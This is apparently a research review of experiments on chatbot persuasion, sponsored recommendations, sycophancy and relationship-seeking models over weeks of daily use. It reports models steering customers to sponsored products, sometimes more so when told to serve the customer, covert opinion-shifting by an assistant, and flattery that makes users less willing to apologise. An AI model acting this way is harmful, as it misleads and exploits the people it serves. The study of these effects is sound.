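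Operators can't rely on instructions alone to stop a chatbot from favouring sponsored products. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often at rates above 90%. The tests used simulated users, so they show what models recommend, not what people buy. Companies have since released newer models, and the tested models differed too much from one another to predict how the newer ones behave.

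Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test with twelve models, most of them not in the original test, and added short requests that an ordinary user could type. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A comparison table works well for flights because it puts two prices side by side.

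It would have helped the fund investors less, because they could already see both sets of fees and often chose wrongly anyway. They needed to know the final value of each fund for the amount they had invested. The chatbot was instructed to do simple calculations on request but to refuse if anyone asked for all the possible payouts, so the operator controlled both the recommendation and some of the help that would have shown investors what was wrong with it.

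### What disclosure changes

Telling people about a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, has had little effect in the experiments. Greubel and colleagues told investors that the participant who represented the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. They had expected this to make people more sceptical, but the bank's chatbot was as influential as the neutral one.

Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked each of those books "Sponsored". Of these people, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels. The difference was not statistically significant, though a real reduction of as much as 12 percentage points would fit the data. The researchers tested the warning and labels in a separate study a few weeks after the first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

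This may be partly because neither disclosure gave people the information they needed to correct the advice. The investors learned that the bank stood to gain, but not from which fund, so the disclosure gave them no reason to prefer either. The label showed book buyers which books were sponsored, but not that the chatbot was playing down all the others.

A different kind of label states only that a machine wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote one message for each policy. Some people saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some to a human policy expert, and others saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the label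 made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

Earlier research is less consistent. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with that label. The contrast is even sharper in the sales calls that Luo and colleagues studied in 2019, where customers bought far less when they knew from the start that the caller was a bot.

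One possible explanation is that a label discourages people from listening without weakening the message for those who do listen. Gallegos and colleagues paid people to read to the end, whereas a customer who learns that a bot has phoned her can hang up. If so, labels would protect people from unwanted sales calls but do little for someone who opens her bank's app to ask for advice. The results may also differ because people have become much more used to AI since 2019.

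Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendations themselves. If two available products give the customer the same benefits and one always costs more, the firm should not recommend the more expensive one unless it records a reason specific to that customer. A bank could automate this check for the two funds, since it needs only the fees and the amount invested. The check would be harder to apply to books, holidays or insurance policies, where a seller can nearly always name some way the sponsored product is better.

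### Rapport or argument?

None of these studies compared warm and plain versions of the same advice, and neither did the counselling trials. All the chatbots in the fund experiment had the same instruction to be friendly, and the book experiment varied what the chatbot promoted and how openly, but not how warm it was. The evidence on rapport is therefore indirect, and most of it suggests that arguments persuade people more than rapport does.

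Investors in the fund experiment had hardly any time to form a relationship with their adviser. Most often they sent a single message, whether to a chatbot or a human, and few sent more than three. Software scored the emotional tone of the human advisers' advice as more positive than that of the chatbots', but the humans persuaded fewer people. A positive tone was still associated with success, so friendliness may have helped a little.

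Greubel and colleagues looked for other explanations in the transcripts. The chatbots mentioned fees more often (in 91% of conversations, against 81% for the human advisers), but the types of argument did not explain their greater success. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it who had given the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73. Controlling for these ratings reduced the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, or to 6.3 points when the analysis also included the measures of language.

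These ratings don't settle the question, because a conversation can seem persuasive for being well reasoned, considerate or fluent, and a single score combines all three. The model that rated the conversations also wrote the chatbots' side of them, so it may have favoured its own writing. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, which makes favouritism less likely but doesn't show which of the three qualities made the conversations seem persuasive.

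Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare arguments on British policy questions. Members of the public then had a text conversation with either a debater or an AI, without being told which. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters changed people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models changed it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

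The AI models wrote replies of nearly 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models lost their advantage over debaters who had been coached against them, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that conversations with many facts were also the most persuasive in earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, and that the claims became less accurate as their number grew.

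When the AI was made slower and briefer, people rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and nearly 7 points lower for how well it understood them. The larger drop in the ratings for argument and learning fits the view that argument matters more than rapport, but some of the lost influence may have come from people feeling less understood.

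The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts in most of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not increase persuasion. Both findings concern political opinions. A customer deciding whether to trust an adviser with her savings may give more weight to whether the adviser seems to care.

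Fundraising is closer to selling, because people part with money. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

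The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, so this information may explain its success. But people also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The experiment can't show whether they liked the AI because it had convinced them, or were convinced partly because they liked it.

The AI's influence faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations. After about four and a half months, it no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading is more reassuring for politics than for sales, because an opinion has to last until election day, while a sales pitch only has to work until the customer pays.

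These were all conversations between strangers, and rapport might matter more with a chatbot that someone uses every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence under those conditions. Participants used a general-purpose assistant for four weeks, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of five. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, over the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, but at the end, members of one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

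Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On the question of whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. This seems to be mainly because the subject rarely came up in the covert group's conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it, 40% of that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But if the whole covert effect came from the other 60%, their opinions would still have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations on average. The assistant made its case only in passing, and some people may have forgotten it by the final survey, whereas the third group answered immediately after the open conversation.

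A few passing remarks therefore did not persuade people, even when they came from a familiar and fairly trusted assistant. The experiment can't show whether familiarity made the covert arguments any more persuasive, because everyone had the same four weeks to get used to the assistant, and nobody heard the arguments from a chatbot they had just met.

A company with something to sell also has an advantage that Velez and colleagues' assistant lacked. Its customers raise the subject themselves, so its chatbot doesn't have to wait for it to come up or slip it into a chat about something else. Someone who asks her bank's chatbot which fund to choose has already started the kind of conversation in which chatbots are most persuasive.

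## Experiments on flattering advice

A chatbot can mislead people by telling them they were right, even when its operator has nothing to sell. The main study of this flattery, called social sycophancy, is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. In its experiments, people told they were right about a quarrel were more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people told they were wrong. It is less clear whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more one-sided than getting no advice. Researchers who tested this on other kinds of decisions found the opposite.

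### How often models take the user's side

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Personal advice is harder to check, and a model can flatter users while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user while approving of what they did.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often models endorse what the user has done or plans to do. They had GPT-4o sort replies into explicit endorsements, explicit rejections and replies with no explicit verdict. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the number of explicit verdicts. For example, a model with 60 endorsements, 20 rejections and 120 replies with no explicit verdict has an endorsement rate of 75%, although only 30% of its replies are endorsements.

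The researchers tested 11 models on three collections of text. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Collection | Items | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the crowd had judged wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
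| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The Reddit posts came from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one post, visitors to a park with no bins had hung their bags of rubbish on a tree branch. One person replied that they were in the wrong because visitors should take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o replied that they were not at fault, called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

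Cheng and colleagues report overall that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed users at more than double the human rate, a gap of 48 points.

The size of the gap between models and people depends on which replies are counted. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, and people often avoided one too. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time on average, roughly twice the 12% for people.

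The models endorsed 51% of the Reddit posters, but they had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have endorsed about 50%. The human rate was zero only because the researchers had selected posts that the crowd condemned. The 51% rate shows that the models often disagreed with the crowd, but not whether they did so to please the user.

### Whether the crowd is a fair standard

People who vote on Reddit may be harsher than most. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter that Science published in July, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly doubted that highly rated online comments reflect how people treat each other in person, since people flatter too. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a blog post on the exchange, quotes Meng's warning that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful.

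In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They had used strangers with no stake in the conflict as their standard because many users expect AI to be neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results to Reddit's. They said it is still unknown whether close friends would side with the user as often as the models did.

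Researchers can test for flattery without a human standard by comparing two verdicts from the same model. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of Reddit posts with their direct replies to the posters. GPT-5 moved from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong" at a rate of 40.6% when it addressed the poster. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 27.7%, and never moved in the other direction. Overly harsh human judges can't explain these changes, because the models themselves had judged the posters to be in the wrong.

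Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used another test that doesn't depend on how harsh the crowd is. They described 1,000 quarrels to four newer models, first from one side and then from the other, and counted how often a model cleared both sides. A model answering at random would do this 25% of the time. A model that clears both sides in most quarrels is probably siding with whoever is asking, though some quarrels may have no guilty party.

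The results depended heavily on whether the researchers used the consumer app or the API, the connection through which developers send requests to a model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of quarrels through the API but 43% in the app. ChatGPT-5.3 did so more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. When Klem and Peters combined this test with three other measures of sycophancy, the app scored higher than the API for three of the four models:

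| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Companies add their own instructions to their apps, which may explain the difference, but the researchers could not test this. Most sycophancy research uses the API, so it may understate how much flattery the public receives.

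The combined scores probably also exaggerate the problem in another way. Three of the four measures count replies that validate the user's feelings, soften criticism or accept the user's account, and a tactful reply may do all three while still telling the user that she was wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite critical human comments to acknowledge the poster's view. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict 98% of the time but scored much higher for sycophancy on measures of this kind. This criticism does not apply to the endorsement rate or the test with two sides of a quarrel, since both count verdicts.

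### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how flattering verdicts affect people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had cleared them. In one dilemma, a man spending Christmas at his brother's home told his family that his wife was six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had miscarried three weeks earlier.

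Participants read either a reply that cleared them or one that criticised them. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, rated how right they had been, and said how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. They told both to be polite and empathetic. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models did when given the same conversations.

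The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who received flattering replies and people who received critical ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | 804 | +62% (2.04 points) | −28% (1.45 points) |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | 801 | +43% (1.53 points) | −21% (1.03 points) |
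| Chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% (1.04 points) | −10% (0.49 points) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. These results are the better guide to ordinary use, and they suggest that one conversation only modestly changes people's willingness to make amends.

In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. The messages are stronger evidence than a rating, because participants had to write any apology themselves. But writing a message in a survey is easier than apologising to someone in person, and the researchers did not check whether participants with real conflicts later made peace.

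People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

The flattering model may have affected users' judgement partly because it seldom mentioned the other person's point of view, which came up in fewer than a tenth of its replies in the live chats. Someone who has forgotten a friend's birthday, for example, might be told several times that she has been under pressure without ever hearing how the friend's evening went. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not test whether a model that took the user's side but also described the other person's feelings would do less damage.

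### A neutral voice does not remove the effect

In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and personal and half were plain. The warm reply to the man at Christmas began "Hey there" and sounded like a close friend, while the plain one gave the same verdict without the affection. The tone made no reliable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment might not have detected it if tone had raised or lowered the effect on feeling right by up to about half a point, but the whole effect was about two points.

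The harm therefore comes mainly from the chatbot's verdict on the user's behaviour, so a company can't remove it by making the chatbot sound more like a machine. If a chatbot tells a user that she did nothing wrong, she has equally little reason to apologise whether its tone is warm or neutral. A neutral tone could make flattery more convincing, since the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers did not randomise how objective the adviser seemed, so this link may have another cause.

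This experiment separates warm wording from flattering content, which none of the counselling or sales studies did. It does not test rapport that develops over time, because each person read a single reply. Training a model to be warm can change its verdicts as well as its tone.

The stated source of the advice made no reliable difference to people's judgement either. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI wrote them all. People trusted the source more and rated the advice more highly when they thought it was human, but flattery affected them just as much when they thought it came from a machine. Gallegos and colleagues similarly found that labelling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

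More explicit warnings did not clearly help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same flattering version of GPT-4o. Some saw no banner above the chat and others saw one of three:

- The plainest banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI, and made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured.
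- Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The strongest added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the data are consistent with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in feeling right. The warnings also didn't make people feel less understood, which may partly explain why they failed.

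Warmth may be useful when a reply is critical. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people critical replies to Reddit posters, next to versions that acknowledged the poster's view but reached the same conclusion. Participants rated the considerate versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the gain for model-written replies was only 0.13 points. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the considerate versions. The overall pattern was the same among participants who believed the poster was wrong.

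These participants judged criticism of someone else, and people may react differently to criticism of themselves. The researchers also found that asking a model to be more considerate can make it more deferential. They largely avoided this by having the model form an independent judgement first and base its considerate reply on that.

### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Cheng and colleagues always compared flattery with criticism. The gap could therefore mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them humbler, or both. The researchers did not include a neutral group because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They also did not test a group that received no advice.

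A later experiment did include a neutral model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral model. After one conversation, users of the flattering model did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The researchers measured different outcomes from the earlier work, so this isn't a failed replication. Someone can feel sure that she was right without blaming her friend any more than before. But the result is a reason to suspect that part of the original gap came from the criticism.

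Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and how much tax someone owed. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or spent about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One resembled an ordinary assistant, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

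The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people who lean towards sharing a lot and those who lean towards sharing little, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and narrowed it in 25 of the 30 decisions. If flattery pushed people further in the direction they already favour, the gap should have widened, as 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted.

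The more flattering chatbot raised considerations supporting people's initial leaning 77% of the time, and the gap was then about the same as with no chatbot. Flattery therefore pushed people towards that leaning, but with the ordinary chatbot, other information more than offset this. For example, someone inclined to keep all $3 might hear two reasons to keep it and one new reason to share it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

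The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattering language did. This supports Cheng and colleagues' finding that content matters more than tone.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results may not apply to quarrels. Their participants could send a ready-made opening message that described the task, so the chatbot had most of the facts it needed to suggest an opposing argument. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, which may leave out what the other person would say. Admitting fault also threatens a person's self-image more than changing an investment does. But the gap narrowed by similar amounts in moral and non-moral decisions, so one study's focus on ethics can't by itself explain the difference.

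Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning people who are in a quarrel to an ordinary assistant, a neutral one or no chatbot, then asking both parties a few weeks later whether either had apologised. They should also include people outside the United States, where customs about apology and blame may differ.

The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred it to criticism. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary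 assistants already give them, and dislike more.

Newer models fit this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including some behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the average imbalance had not grown since 2024. Cheng and colleagues' concern that companies have little reason to reduce flattery therefore still looks justified, but these tests show no sign that competition is increasing it.

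## Experiments on daily use over several weeks

People who preferred flattering replies gave their opinion within minutes of reading them. Even the 20-minute advice trial, which checked on people weeks later, gave them only one conversation. A single session can't show whether someone would still enjoy the chatbot the twentieth time, or miss it if it disappeared. Rapport between people changes as they get to know each other, so there is reason to expect rapport with chatbots to change too.

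Two large trials in which people talked with a chatbot daily for four weeks suggest that a chatbot that tries to befriend its users is more appealing at first, but loses most of that advantage within a month. They also suggest that it leaves users sadder to part with it but no better off. The evidence that daily use causes addiction or serious harm is much weaker.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an experience, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, because people return to what they enjoy. But someone may keep opening a phone game every night for weeks after it has begun to bore them. In severe cases, such as gambling or drug addiction, people continue despite serious damage to their health or income. More often, the activity only takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

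Growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself. In a new friendship, excitement also fades while attachment deepens, but a good friend keeps offering support and understanding. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people are better off, as well as how much they like a chatbot and how much they want to go back to it.

### Adjusting how much a model seeks a bond

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured all three in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They needed a chatbot whose relationship-seeking behaviour they could set precisely and users could not change by asking. This behaviour included the chatbot joking, claiming to have feelings or life experiences, disclosing more about itself over time and showing investment in the user.

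A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to shift these activations. They used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted the vector until adding it at a middle layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding ones less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. Training did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

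The researchers could then choose a dose by multiplying the vector by a number, written λ:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose two of the activations are 2 and 5, and the matching numbers in the vector are 1 and −2. A dose of 0.5 changes the activations to 2.5 and 4, and a dose of −0.5 changes them to 1.5 and 6. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model's replies were cold and formal at −1, the same as usual at 0 and most aimed at forming a bond at 1.

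The experiment used steering instead of a system prompt, which would have been simpler, because users can persuade a model to abandon the manner its prompt sets. When simulated users asked models to change their manner partway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the prompted models' scores moved by about four points. In a preliminary study with 297 people, participants found the model more relationship-seeking as the steering got stronger, and its replies remained about equally coherent.

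The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. People who used the friendlier versions therefore probably heard more agreement too, and the trials can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

### Four weeks with a friendly or a cold model

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions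 again about a month later.

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (doses of 0.5 and 1) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not reliable) | No reliable change in the difference |
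| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with the relationship-seeking model |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with the relationship-seeking model |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |

Engagement ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking model and rose by about 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding one. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes contributed about equally to narrowing the gap between the models by nearly 7 points, from 11 to 4. An operator that tested both versions for only a day would therefore greatly overestimate how much more its regular users would enjoy the relationship-seeking one.

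People never found the friendly model more useful. The difference in helpfulness was close to zero, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 2 points. Bickmore and Picard's trial of the exercise adviser Laura had a similar result twenty years earlier.

The comparison is between a friendly model and a deliberately cold one, so making an ordinary assistant friendlier would probably have smaller effects. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps partly because relationship-seeking models seemed to remember people even when they didn't. Among participants whose model had no memory, relationship-seeking models scored 13 points higher for seeming to remember them.

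### Sadness at parting

The rise in sadness is the main evidence that wanting grew while liking faded, but it came mostly in the last week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks they knew they would talk to the model again on Monday, but in the fourth they knew the conversations were ending. Part of the rise may therefore be ordinary sadness about an ending. The rise was somewhat steeper with relationship-seeking models, which suggests that people had more to miss.

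Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of attachment in people's behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, though that comparison was not randomised. Within the four-week trial, people with relationship-seeking models did not say goodbye reliably more often overall than those with relationship-avoiding ones, partly because goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting.

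The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had each risen or fallen over the month, to see whether the two moved in different directions in the same person. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more but were less sad to part from it. The remaining 23% liked it less but were sadder to part from it, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency.

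A relationship-seeking model made this last pattern more common, with about one more person showing it for every 23 given that model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model, the figure was one in 11, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding model. The sorting used only the direction of change, not its size, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly would count.

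Sadness is also an indirect measure of wanting, because a person can be sad that something is over and make no effort to get it back. The researchers scheduled a conversation for every weekday, so they couldn't observe whether people with the friendly model would have chosen to use it more.

### No gain in well-being

Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact into an emotional health score and a social health score. After four weeks, emotional health was the same with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, and any difference was probably no larger than about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health did not differ reliably either. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly model (by 2.5 points out of 100), but this advantage shrank over the month.

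People who discussed emotional matters every day for four weeks ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional conversations don't seem to have done direct harm, since people who had them ended up about as well as people who had talked to the model only once. The policy group did better than the one-conversation group, perhaps because daily debate was stimulating. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the four-week or the one-conversation trial, so this explanation is tentative.

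### Why a moderate dose had the largest effects

Ratings for engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. A user may enjoy a chatbot that jokes and asks about her day, but be put off when it tells her about its childhood.

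People became most attached to the mildly friendly version of the chatbot, so a company can't assume a model is safer because it doesn't declare love. Addictive drugs, by contrast, tend to create more dependence at higher doses.

Ordinary models have been moving towards that dose. Kirk and colleagues sent the same 100 messages to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama to the peak. The test relied on single replies and another model's judgement. It also can't show whether the trend has continued in the many models released since.

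### Choosing a human or an AI listener

Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to an AI, but outside a trial people can often choose between a chatbot and another person, and sometimes they want one and get the other. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined this choice in three studies with 1,951 people in total. The first, with 250 people, was a survey about what people expected from each kind of listener. In the other two, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI or human partner for a five-minute text conversation and told them which they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

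Across the three studies, 63% to 76% of people chose the AI. They expected it to be much less judgemental than a stranger and about as supportive. Those who chose a human expected a person to be far more supportive than the AI and no more judgemental.

After exclusions, the analysis of the conversations included 944 people. Among those who had chosen an AI, people who got one were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people who got a human, and they found it more empathetic and enjoyable. Those who had chosen a human were about half a point more satisfied with the AI than with a human listener, but did not find it reliably more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received the messages.

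This helps to explain why AI has done so well in other comparisons of emotional support. But the human listeners here were strangers in the same online study, and their messages averaged about 15 words, compared with 57 for the AI. A friend who knows the people involved, or a trained counsellor, might do much better.

Shi and colleagues then asked people whether they would choose an AI or a human next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared whether people had first wanted an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that each conversation makes people more likely to return to the same kind of listener.

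Most of the gap, however, came from the human conversations. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had already chosen one before the conversation, and that share hardly changed. Among people assigned to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People who talked to a stranger found that person much less judgemental than they had expected. The result could therefore equally support giving people more chances to talk to each other.

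### A month of ChatGPT

The fourth study by Shi and colleagues used data from a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both to talk to about personal issues.

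| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Preferences shifted towards AI among people who discussed personal topics and barely changed among those who discussed non-personal ones. They also shifted towards AI by 9.5 points among people who could discuss anything, although only about a tenth of those conversations were mainly about emotional support. Occasional personal talk may be enough to cause the shift, or people may have come to think better of ChatGPT because they could use it for whatever came up.

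The groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen AI. Chance rarely produces a gap that large in groups of this size. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were analysed, and those who stayed may have differed between groups. Shi and colleagues still found the effect after adjusting for people's starting preferences, but the result would be more convincing if the groups had started out alike. They also asked people what they would do and did not measure whom they later talked to.

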